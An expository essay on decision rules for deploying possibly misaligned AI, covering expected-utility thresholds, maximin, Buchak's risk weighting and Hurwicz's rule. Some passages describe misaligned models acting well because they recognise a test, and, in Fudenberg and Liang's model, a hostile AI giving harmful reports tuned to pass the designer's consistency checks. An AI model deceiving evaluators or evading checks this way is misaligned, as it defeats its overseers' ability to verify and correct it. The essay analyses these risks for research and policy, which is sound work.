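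Small changes in the assumptions lower the limit considerably. Discounting future years at 3% a year, as one of Bostrom's later models does, lowers it to about 44%. The limit depends even more on the alternative to launching now. If a one-year delay would remove the risk, waiting is better whenever the present risk is above about 2.4%, given Bostrom's death rates. A company that withholds one model usually delays the benefits of AI rather than giving them up forever, so the 97% limit has little bearing on whether to deploy that model.

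If safety research reduces an initial 20% risk by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is about eight months without discounting and 2.6 years with it. Bostrom's overall advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast development followed by a short pause before full deployment, during which researchers can study the finished system.

One version of the model includes safety tests. The decision-maker starts by giving equal probability to seven levels of risk from 1% to 99%, which average 50%, so this version also relies on the principle of insufficient reason. The tests improve the decision, but Bostrom assumes that a system's chance of failing one equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 99% risk therefore passes only 1% of the time. Evaluation awareness would let dangerous systems pass far more often, making the tests much less useful.

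The most common objection is that Bostrom's paper leaves out future people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that it does so even though Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. As a rough calculation, suppose humanity would otherwise survive for another million years at its present size, and that a year of a future person's life counts as much as a year of anyone's life now. Extinction would then lose about a million years of life per person alive today, and the limit would fall from 97% to about 0.14%. Someone who thinks that aligned AI would also make the long-term future much better could defend a higher limit, but would have to estimate how much better.

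Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could be read as the expected fraction of people who die at launch. Then a 50% chance that everyone dies is equivalent in the model to the certain death of half of humanity. Most people who care at all about humanity's future would think the 50% chance of extinction is worse, since it might leave no survivors. Many would also refuse the certain death of half of humanity, whatever the average lifespan.

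Haggstrom also objects that the analysis substitutes wellbeing for what people want. Haggstrom thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He suggests asking for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives and friends, but argues that it roughly cancels out because the young and the old care about each other. That argument doesn't cover people who care about future generations or who object to others gambling with their lives.

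### Growiec and Prettner and the value of extra wealth

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner choosing for humanity. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If AI takes over decision-making and is aligned, growth might reach 30%. If it is misaligned, everyone dies immediately and utility is zero from then on. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

The result depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and total utility has a ceiling. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, based on studies of individual behavior. At that value, the planner accepts AI takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. At 2, the risk must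 be below about one in 87,000.

These limits are also sensitive to how far people's consumption today is above the level at which life has zero utility, a figure that gets little attention. Working backwards from the published limits gives a ratio of about 47,000 between the two. If the zero point were a dollar a day, people today would be consuming $47,000 a day. At a risk aversion of 1.5, they would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so the planner would risk almost nothing for more. With a ratio of 47, they would have about 85%, and the same formulas give much higher limits.

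| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk if people today are 47 times above the zero point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The planner in the first row accepts any risk short of certain extinction because utility is unbounded and grows faster than it is discounted. The expected value of success is therefore infinite, and remains infinite when multiplied by a small probability. This looks more like a fault in the formula than a good reason to accept the risk.

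Part of the qualitative conclusion still holds after the recalculation, since a planner with a risk aversion above 1 remains much more cautious than one with a risk aversion of 1 or less. But "almost completely safe", which is a fair description of a 0.28% limit, describes a 9% limit poorly, so the paper's strongest claim needs a better defence of the zero point.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge other limits and warn readers to treat the results with caution. Economists estimate risk aversion from individuals' ordinary choices, and nobody knows whether the same number should apply to humanity's attitude to extinction. Their utility function also uses one coefficient for two different things, risk aversion and willingness to trade present consumption for future consumption.

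They also find that the planner can accept a risk and still be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept extinction risks of up to 45%, yet would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. This gives a developer reason to spend heavily on reducing the probability of misalignment even when the threshold calculation favours deployment.

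The two studies differ mainly in what they assume AI provides, which is centuries of life in Bostrom's and more consumption in Growiec and Prettner's. Growiec and Prettner leave any reduction in other causes of death out of their main calculations, though they agree that including it would favour AI. Bostrom cites earlier work by the economist Charles Jones, in which letting AI reduce mortality greatly raised the acceptable risk. When Bostrom assumes that extra years of life lose value as they accumulate, his conclusions become only somewhat more cautious.

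A planner who expects AI to make people rich but not long-lived should be careful, while one who expects it to cure ageing may accept much more risk, unless that planner also counts future generations. Two developers who agree that the probability of extinction is 5% can still reach opposite conclusions from the same rule if they value the possible gains and losses differently.

### Delegating to an imperfectly aligned system

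Herrmann and colleagues apply expected utility to the smaller question of whether to delegate a decision to an agent. In their framework, the answer depends on the agent's accuracy and reach (the range of decisions and options open to it) as well as its alignment.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she opens it, she expects to gain 2 on average. She could let Bob decide instead. Bob has learned one value that the box does not contain, but he also values every outcome either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. His information sometimes saves her from the −5, but his different values sometimes make him open a bad box or leave a good one closed. On average she gets about 1.92 by delegating, so she should decide for herself. (The paper's own scores show a wider gap, because they leave out two gains that its appendix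 lists.)

The result can reverse when the delegate has access to more options. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three kinds of box and Bob to five, including the two best. If each kind is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 alone and 1.9 by delegating to Bob. Even if Bob kept a fee of 1 for himself, a mild form of misalignment, Alice would still gain by delegating.

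An AI system's greater reach can also do harm. According to the paper, the system may have options that people don't, such as sophisticated manipulation, and delegation can be a mistake if the system faces riskier decisions than its user would have. This gives some support to limited deployment, which narrows what the system can do but keeps part of the benefit of its accuracy. For example, a company might sensibly let a model write routine code but not manage the next training run.

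The method still requires a prior. Alice knows how far Bob's values might differ from hers and how likely each difference is, but a developer with an uninformative audit knows neither. The paper suggests learning by trial and error which agents to trust, and adds that this works less well as the stakes rise. Trial and error doesn't work at all if the first error is a catastrophe.

### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

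The threshold formula can also fail when the possible losses have no upper limit. Suppose a loss of 1,000 has a 1% chance, and each loss ten times larger is half as likely as the one before. The first loss adds 10 to the expected loss, the second 50 and the third 250, so the total is infinite. If each larger loss were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, the contributions would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, for a total of 20. The decision therefore depends on how quickly probability falls as losses grow, among disasters that nobody has ever observed.

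In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind, the dismal theorem, for climate change. Because there is little data about extreme warming, a reasonable probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Weitzman combined this with a utility function in which the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss is then infinite, which seems to imply that society should make almost any sacrifice to reduce it.

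William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs both assumptions. If the tail is thinner or losses are limited, the result is no longer infinite. Weitzman had also considered putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depended heavily on the value chosen. For AI, a limit on the loss seems reasonable, at least for someone who regards extinction as the worst outcome. The limit also gives the threshold a minimum. If no loss can exceed a million, the threshold in the example cannot fall below about 0.01%.

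The thought experiment Pascal's mugging shows the same difficulty without a probability distribution. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe the promise, but you can't give it a probability of exactly zero. Whatever tiny probability you choose, the stranger can raise the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility. Similarly, someone could demand that a company withhold a harmless spelling checker because it might destroy trillions of future lives. Someone else could reply that withholding it might prevent trillions of future lives from existing. With numbers that large on both sides, the least reliable estimates determine which option has the higher expected utility.

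Haggstrom cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value of at least 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Haggstrom had already described feeling extremely uneasy that politicians might take this claim literally as a guide to policy. The multiplication may be correct, but nobody can measure a change in risk that small, or even tell whether a policy has raised or lowered the risk.

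One common reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This answers the mugger, but it can fail when many small risks add up. If a thousand companies each release a system with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, each can ignore its own risk, even though the combined risk is about one in 2,000. Another reply is that the probability that a promise or threat will be carried out should fall at least as fast as its size grows, since anyone can name a larger number. This is sensible for the mugger, but harder to apply to a scientific argument whose large numbers come from the size of the world's population or the length of the future.

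Even the sceptics' 0.1% is not tiny by the standards of ordinary safety decisions. Airlines operate roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day, so if 0.1% of them crashed, there would be about 100 crashes daily. The probabilities in the example are therefore too high for the comparison critics sometimes make between concern about AI and Pascal's mugging.

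## Choosing by the worst case

A developer who can't defend any single probability of misalignment can instead compare options by how badly each could turn out. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) connects such rules with the maxim "Live to fight another day". Maximin, the simplest, uses no probabilities, while maxmin expected utility uses the set of priors.

### Maximin

Under maximin, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He called it minimax because he worked with losses. In the deployment example, the worst outcomes are −1000 for full deployment, −80 for limited deployment and 0 for withholding, so the developer withholds.

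Because only the ranking of the outcomes matters, the developer would still withhold if a successful full deployment were worth a million instead of 100, or if a misaligned system under limited deployment caused a harm of 1 instead of 80.

Maximin doesn't always favour withholding the model, though. Suppose a careless competitor might take the market and cause a loss of 200 if the developer withheld its model, and limited deployment would prevent this. The worst outcome of withholding would then be −200, so limited deployment, whose worst outcome is −80, would be the maximin choice.

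### The charge of infinite risk aversion

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) writes that most theorists favoured maximin or a variant of it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, then turned to expected utility as they noticed how often maximin gave unacceptable advice. He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had revived maximin for choosing principles of justice and had set conditions on its use.

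In Harsanyi's main example, someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street or getting married.

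Harsanyi's underlying objection is that maximin lacks continuity. If misalignment were impossible, the developer should deploy fully and collect the 100, but maximin would require withholding even if misalignment had only one chance in a trillion. Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let a very unlikely event control a decision no matter how small its probability. He adds that maximin is reasonable only when the option it selects has an expected utility about as high as the best available.

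Other economists put the complaint in terms of risk aversion. Sunstein quotes Richard Musgrave, who argued that people would follow maximin only if their risk aversion were infinite. Anyone less risk-averse would accept a slightly lower guaranteed minimum for the chance of a much larger gain.

Sunstein thinks the standard charge that choosing by the worst case is infinitely risk-averse is wrong. Risk aversion is an attitude to odds, and under pure Knightian uncertainty the chooser has no odds. The charge therefore assumes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have. This reply also weakens Harsanyi's examples, because people know roughly how rarely planes crash and so aren't choosing under pure uncertainty.

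However, Sunstein concedes that the charge can succeed when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators knew that the probability of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still require them to eliminate it. The uncertainty in the deployment example is bounded too. Even the most worried group accepts that the system is at least three times as likely to be aligned as misaligned, and a developer who uses maximin ignores this. Sunstein's defence is stronger for a developer who distrusts the bounds, perhaps because they come from estimates of a different event.

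### Maxmin expected utility

A developer who trusts the bounds on the probability of misalignment can use maxmin expected utility, also called gamma-maximin. The developer calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Expected utility is linear in the probability, so the developer needs to check only the two ends of the range.

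| Option | Expected utility at 0.001 | Expected utility at 0.25 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 98.9 | −175 | −175 |
| Limited deployment | 29.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer chooses limited deployment. If the set of probabilities ran from 0 to 1, each option's lowest expected utility would be its worst outcome in the payoff table, so the rule would be the same as maximin, while with a single prior it would be the same as maximising expected utility. Because the rule depends on the range of probabilities, it is much less vulnerable than maximin to Harsanyi's objection. With a range of 0.02% to 0.05%, for example, full deployment would have a lowest expected utility of more than 99, and the developer would choose it.

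### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989) gave the rule a foundation like the one Savage had given expected utility, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They started from another of Ellsberg's thought experiments. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability explains both preferences, because being indifferent between the colours in urn B implies a 50% chance of each, which would make the two urns equally attractive.

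A set of priors does explain it. If the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected winnings from a bet on either colour are $40, compared with $50 for urn A.

These choices conflict with the independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under the axiom, someone who prefers option A to option B must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is.

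Choosing by the worst case can reverse a preference between two options when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from zero to 100%, and treat dollars as utility. A sure $10 is then better than a bet that pays $100 on black, which guarantees nothing. Now replace each option with a coin flip between that option and a $100 bet on red from the same urn. The flip between the black and red bets gives exactly a 50% chance of $100, whatever the urn contains, so it is worth $50. The flip between the sure $10 and the red bet guarantees an expected value of only $5. The preference reverses because the bets on black and red hedge each other.

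Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore replaced independence with two weaker axioms. Certainty-independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third, but only if the third gives the same result in every state and so can't hedge against anything. Uncertainty aversion requires someone who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The remaining axioms are mostly standard. People can compare any two options, their preferences are transitive and don't jump suddenly as the odds change, and they never prefer an option that is worse in every state.

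Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if they choose as if they were maximising the lowest expected utility over some set of priors. The theorem doesn't specify which priors belong in the set. As with Savage's single probability, an observer infers the set from the person's choices. Two developers with the same evidence could both satisfy every axiom even if one's range of probabilities for misalignment stops at 5% and the other's goes up to 50%.

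They also interpret the set as the probability distributions that are actually possible. They connect this interpretation with Wald, who thought minimax was generally reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". The deployment example needs this interpretation because its set is supposed to come from the evidence. The axioms don't justify using every prior that the evidence allows, so a developer has to defend that step separately.

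### Whoever sets the top of the range

Full and limited deployment both do worst when misalignment is most likely, so only the highest probability in the range affects the decision. The developer in effect applies the expected utility thresholds to the most worried expert's estimate, deploying fully if it is below 7.1%, withholding if it is above 27.3%, and choosing limited deployment in between.

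The sceptics could therefore lower their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million without changing the developer's decision. But one more expert who said 30% would lower the worst expected utility of limited deployment to −3, and the developer would withhold.

People who want a particular decision would then have a strong incentive to influence who counts as an expert. A company that wants to release its model would try to have the highest estimate excluded, and its opponents would look for someone with a higher one. A regulator using the rule would need to set the criteria for including estimates before anyone knew which ones would qualify.

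The verdict in favour of limited deployment is also sensitive to small increases in the top of the range. It would hold if the top fell from 25% to 8%, but not if it rose to 28%. No survey of opinion about AI risk is precise enough to distinguish 25% from 28%.

### What the worst case leaves out

A developer who looks only at the lowest expected utility can give up a large gain for a slightly better worst case. Suppose a wider release yields 90 if the system is aligned and −262 if it is misaligned. At a 25% probability of misalignment, its expected utility is 2, compared with 2.5 for limited deployment, so the developer rejects it. Yet the wider release has the higher expected utility at every probability below 24.8%, and at 0.1% the difference is about 60.

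A defender of the rule could point out that the set has no weights, so being better across nearly the whole range doesn't make the wider release probably better. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why an advantage of 0.5 at one end should completely override an advantage of 60 at the other.

The loss is larger under maximin because the developer also ignores the upper bound. Sunstein imagines a technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, with no probabilities for either. A regulator using maximin would ban it, even if society could easily absorb the loss.

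Sunstein's most serious objection to maximin is that it can misdirect spending when a society faces many dangers at once. In his example, a society faces as many as a thousand hazards that could each be catastrophic, with unknown probabilities. It also faces many extremely bad but not catastrophic hazards, some with a 90% chance of happening. Eliminating any hazard is expensive, so a society that follows maximin might spend everything on one possible catastrophe and have nothing left for harms that are very likely. A government that devoted its whole safety budget to one AI model could make the same mistake.

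### Changing plans and refusing information

Maxmin expected utility can also cause problems in decisions with several stages. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

An urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet that pays 10 on red or yellow has an expected value of 6.7. A bet that pays 10 on black or yellow guarantees an expected value of only 3.3, because there might be no yellow balls. Someone who chooses by the worst case therefore plans to bet on red or yellow.

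The person then learns that the ball is not yellow. If they update each prior separately, the chance of red could be anything from zero to two thirds, and the chance of black anything from one third to one. The bet on red or yellow now guarantees nothing, while the other bet still guarantees 3.3, so the person wants to switch. This is odd because both bets would have paid 10 on yellow, and ruling it out seems to give no reason to switch.

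Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider several ways of dealing with the conflict and find a cost in each:

- A person who doesn't foresee the switch can end up with the bet on black or yellow minus a fee, when the same bet was available at the start without the fee. This leaves them worse off whatever colour the ball is.
- A person who does foresee it may prefer not to find out whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.
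- A person who adjusts their beliefs so as to keep to the original plan can be influenced by money they have already spent. In one example, the person can pay 3 at the start to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. They pay, and on learning that it isn't yellow they bet on red. If the price had been 4, they would have declined, and on learning the same thing they would have bet on black.

The same problem can affect a safety audit. In the earlier example, 95% of aligned systems pass the audit, as does an unknown share of misaligned ones, from 5% to 95%. Without the audit, the lowest expected utility of limited deployment is 2.5. A pass leaves the highest probability of misalignment at 25%, so the developer still chooses limited deployment, but a fail raises it to about 86%, so the developer withholds the system.

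In the worst case for this plan, the prior is 25% and the audit is useless, with 5% of systems failing it for reasons unrelated to alignment. The developer would withhold those systems for nothing, so the plan's lowest expected utility is about 2.4. This is less than 2.5, so a developer who worked it out before running the audit would refuse the audit, even though it is free.

The cause is that the developer doesn't know how often misaligned systems pass the audit. If it knew that only 5% of them pass, it could deploy the system fully after a pass and withhold it after a fail, and the audit would raise the lowest expected utility from 2.5 to about 59.

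In *Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi argues that people who care about ambiguity can fully have any two of three things they would like, but not all three. They would like to be free to hold any attitude to ambiguity, to choose at each stage by looking only at what can still happen, and to carry out the plans they made earlier. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that failing to foresee a change of plan is irrational, because it can leave a person worse off in every state. He also shares some of their doubts about letting the past influence later beliefs.

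But Siniscalchi argues that people in these examples refuse information because they can't stop their later selves from acting on it, not because they dislike information. If they could bind themselves to a plan, learning more could never hurt, since the plan could ignore the news. Because they can't, they refuse the information when they value commitment more than what they would learn. Siniscalchi considers this an ordinary economic trade-off and says that calling it embarrassing only expresses a preference for a different theory.

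In the audit example, this reply is correct but not very comforting. A developer who could make a binding commitment could run the audit without loss, but only by promising to go ahead with limited deployment even if the system failed the audit. Few regulators would accept a safety audit on those terms. The loss here is small, about 0.1, but a regulator who let developers use this rule would be wise to make audits compulsory.

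Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute Ellsberg's choices to a habit. People learn to avoid unknown odds when an opponent could manipulate the odds, and they do the same with an urn that nobody is manipulating. If so, suspicion may be more reasonable when deploying AI than when drawing from an urn. A company that wants to sell a model can choose which evidence to publish, and a misaligned model may behave well because it recognises a test.

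### Giving bad outcomes more weight

There can be reasons for caution even when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is pessimism about probabilities that one doesn't know precisely, from risk avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes more weight even when their probabilities are known. The paper defends risk avoidance as the better basis for the precautionary principle.

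The difference becomes clear if the developer learns that the probability of misalignment is exactly 5%. The set of probabilities then has only one member, and a developer using maxmin expected utility would deploy fully, for an expected utility of 45. Not knowing the odds is no longer a reason for caution, yet many people would still hesitate to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe.

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) defends a rule that allows for this hesitation, called risk-weighted expected utility. The chooser starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome and adds the possible improvement over it, multiplied by a function of the improvement's probability. This function, called the risk function, expresses how much the chooser cares about the better outcomes. Ordinary expected utility multiplies the improvement by the probability itself.

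A cautious developer might square the probability of alignment. If the chance of misalignment is 5%, the 95% chance of alignment then counts as 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Full deployment scores −1000 + 0.9025 × 1100 = −7.25, although its expected utility is 45. Limited deployment scores −80 + 0.9025 × 110, or about 19.3, so the developer chooses it.

| How the developer weights the probability of the better outcome | Full deployment is best below | Withholding is best above |
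|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (expected utility) | 7.1% | 27.3% |
| Squared | 3.6% | 14.7% |
| Raised to the power 2.5 | 2.9% | 12.0% |

As the power rises without limit, the rule approaches maximin. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives good outcomes no weight. She tentatively suggests that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. A power of 2 gives the worse half three times as much weight, and a power of 2.5 gives it nearly five times as much.

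People may reasonably differ within that limit, so someone who decides for others needs to know whose attitude to risk to use. Buchak argues that if we don't know how much risk people would accept, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. Her example is a carpool driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

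Buchak applies this to climate policy with illustrative numbers. Unrestricted emissions give future people a 5% chance of −10,000 and a 95% chance of 500. Limiting emissions gives them a 1% chance of −10,000 and a 99% chance of 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With the power 2.5, however, they score about −764, compared with −248 for limiting emissions. Since we don't know how future people feel about risk, Buchak thinks we should presume that they prefer the limits.

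Most people a misaligned AI system could harm have not agreed to the risk either, so the same argument would support the lowest thresholds in the table. But the argument is more convincing when the worst result of precaution is a late arrival. If the withheld model would have helped to find a cure for a disease, patients who died in the meantime would have a complaint too. Buchak acknowledges that she can't explain why people may complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. She also leaves open what to do when some people receive very large benefits and others bear the risk.

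Risk avoidance doesn't remove the need for a prior. A developer who squares the probability would deploy fully if misalignment had a 0.1% chance and withhold if it had a 25% chance, so the experts' disagreement matters as much as before. Buchak leaves imprecise probabilities for later work. She notes that many models or people may agree that a danger exceeds the threshold for precaution, but in the deployment example they don't. A developer could combine both kinds of caution by squaring the probability and then taking the lowest score over the set of priors. Full deployment would score about −381 and limited deployment about −18, so the developer would withhold.

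## Weighing the best case against the worst, and limiting what the AI can affect

A developer who uses maximin ignores how well each option could turn out. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise for people who have too little evidence to support probabilities. Under his rule, the developer gives part of the weight to an option's worst outcome and the rest to its best, then chooses the option with the highest weighted average. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) traces the rule to a three-page discussion paper.

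### The Hurwicz rule on the payoff table

Let α be the weight on the worst outcome, though some authors attach it to the best outcome instead. Full deployment scores 100 × (1 − α) − 1000 × α, or 100 − 1100α. Limited deployment scores 30 − 110α, and withholding scores zero. These are the earlier expected utilities with α in place of the probability of misalignment, so the thresholds are the same. The developer deploys fully if α is below 7.1% and withholds if it is above 27.3%. Someone who weights the best and worst cases equally withholds, and even an optimist who gives the worst case a weight of only 20% chooses limited deployment.

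The rule matches expected utility because none of the three options does better when the system is misaligned than when it is aligned. Suppose the developer could also withhold the system and pay for an investigation, which yields 20 if it uncovers misalignment and −10 if there is none. With α at 25%, the investigation scores 12.5 and beats the other three options. It would still score highest if the chance of misalignment were one in a million, because the developer puts 75% of the weight on the best outcome, which here is finding misalignment.

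### An attitude in place of a probability

For the original three options, the developer has to defend a level of caution instead of a probability. Nobody has to pretend that the evidence supports 3%, and experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 250 can agree on the weight α. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that governments can't explain the forecasts they rely on. A government could explain α as a policy about how cautious to be, set it before any particular model was ready, and apply it to every company.

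The drawback of the Hurwicz rule is that evidence about misalignment doesn't affect the decision. Even if the AI passes an excellent audit, the best and worst possible outcomes stay the same, so the developer has no reason to choose differently. Harsanyi's objection to maximin therefore applies to the Hurwicz rule too.

An attitude is also harder to dispute than a probability. A company that wants to release its model can call itself optimistic and set α at 5%, and no auditor could prove it wrong. Holding the company to the same α in all its decisions would help, but no single value suits both ordinary and catastrophic stakes. If a misaligned system could cause a loss of a million, full deployment requires an α below 0.008%. A company that gave the worst case that little weight in every decision would be choosing almost entirely by the best case.

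Some theorists interpret α as a probability. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reports Strat's proposal to treat it as the decision-maker's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. On that reading, the developer needs the same evidence to justify α as to justify a probability of misalignment, so the rule does not avoid the dispute.

A developer who trusts the range of priors can take some of the evidence into account by averaging each option's lowest and highest expected utility over the set, with weight α on the lowest. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) uses this rule, called α-maxmin, because it takes the set as input and doesn't require a single prior. In the example, the developer deploys fully if α is below 28% and otherwise chooses limited deployment. The developer never withholds the AI, because limited deployment has a positive expected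 utility at both ends of the range.

For this table, α-maxmin is equivalent to picking a prior partway along the range. An α of one half gives 12.55%, the average of the sceptics' and the concerned group's estimates. A good audit can now change the decision by moving the ends of the range, but so can one extreme expert. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* also describes a way to calculate α from the evidence, so that the decision-maker is more cautious when the evidence is more ambiguous. That would stop a company from choosing its own level of optimism, though someone would still have to choose the measure of ambiguity.

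### Outcomes in the middle

With more than two states, the developer also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose the table had a third column for mild misalignment, where full deployment yields −300 and full deployment with a fast recall procedure yields −50. If their other payoffs are identical, the recall version dominates, but the two have the same Hurwicz score for every α. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) gives an abstract example of the same flaw.

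Hurwicz had an argument for looking only at the extremes. One of his assumptions was that merging two states should not affect a choice between options that don't distinguish between them. This is attractive because lists of states are often arbitrary, which is what made the principle of insufficient reason unreliable. But it conflicts with dominance:

- Option A pays 0 in the first of three states and 10 in the other two. Option B pays 10 in the first and 0 in the other two.
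- If the developer merges the second and third states, A and B become mirror images. A developer who knows nothing about the states should then be indifferent between them.
- Option C pays 10 only in the third state. It is B with the states in a different order, so the developer should be indifferent between B and C, and therefore between A and C.
- However, A dominates C, because it pays the same in the first and third states and more in the second.

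In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, Gustafsson (2022) uses a similar argument to show that every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities depends on how one divides up the states. Giving up dominance to avoid this dependence seems worse than accepting it.

Gaspars-Wieloch (2013), in *Modifications of the Hurwicz's decision rule*, shows how odd the results can be. One investment pays $10 million in one scenario and $1 million in four others. A second pays $1 million in one scenario and $9.5 million in the other four. The first has the higher Hurwicz score unless α is 1, when they tie. Gaspars-Wieloch suggests averaging several of the best and several of the worst outcomes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* gives a weight to every outcome, ranked from worst to best, which respects dominance as long as no weight is zero. Both changes make the score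 depend on how many scenarios are listed. Preferring four good scenarios to one makes sense only if the scenarios are about equally likely, so both changes partly rely on the principle of insufficient reason.

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang apply Hurwicz's weighted average to AI. The decision-maker in their model chooses both whether to use the AI and how much it can affect.

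A designer must decide which patients receive a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and not treating is worth 0. From past data, the designer knows what share of each subgroup, such as an age bracket, needs the treatment. An AI might identify the individuals who need it if it is also given attributes such as their diet or the timing of their arrhythmias. The designer chooses which attributes to reveal to the AI, without knowing how they relate to the need for treatment.

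The AI then reports that relationship, and the designer treats everyone in any category where, according to the report, at least half need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned AI, which also knows the truth, reports whatever will hurt the designer most. To avoid detection, the misaligned AI must keep its report consistent with what the designer already knows, which is how common each attribute is and what share of each subgroup needs treatment.

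The best-case payoff is what the designer gets if the AI is aligned and the attributes are as useful as possible. The worst-case payoff is what the designer gets if the AI is misaligned and the true relationship is the one that lets the AI do the most harm.

Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer reveals an attribute that 40% of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, so the designer treats only them and gets a payoff of 0.4.

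In the worst case, the same patients need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them need it and that two thirds of the other 60% do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the data. The designer then treats the whole 60%, none of whom need it, for a payoff of −0.6, so checking the AI against known facts doesn't prevent the worst possible targeting.

### Trust, hedge and distrust

Fudenberg and Liang call a pair of best-case and worst-case payoffs efficient if no other choice of attributes, or lottery over such choices, gives a payoff at least as high in both cases and higher in one. The efficient pairs form a frontier, and a designer who uses the Hurwicz rule always has a best choice at one of the frontier's corners. When 40% of patients need treatment, the frontier has three corners.

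| Corner | Attribute revealed to the AI | Best case | Worst case | Chosen when α is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | One that 40% of patients have | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Hedge | One that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The hedge point works because the AI's claims are checked against the data. To get a category treated, the AI has to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. If just under 20% of patients have the attribute, the rest make up more than 80%, and half of that would exceed the known 40%. The AI therefore can't get the larger category treated, and can at most have the smaller one treated wrongly.

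This protection fails when the attribute is more common. If 30% of patients have it, the best case rises to 0.3, but a misaligned AI can get the other 70% treated. Treatment must be correct for some of that group, amounting to at least 10% of the population, so the worst case is −0.5. (The paper's text implies −0.7, which leaves out those patients.) A coin flip between the trust and hedge points has the same best case and a worst case of only −0.4.

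The best intermediate choices single out rare groups, because the designer can't verify how the AI uses an attribute but can limit how many people the AI's advice affects. If 30% of patients need treatment and the designer will accept mistreating at most 10%, the attribute should pick out no more than 10% of patients, either as one group or as several rarer ones.

When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of a subgroup need treatment, the frontier is a straight line with no hedge point. Each gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst, so the designer trusts the AI fully when α is below one half and excludes it entirely when α is above one half.

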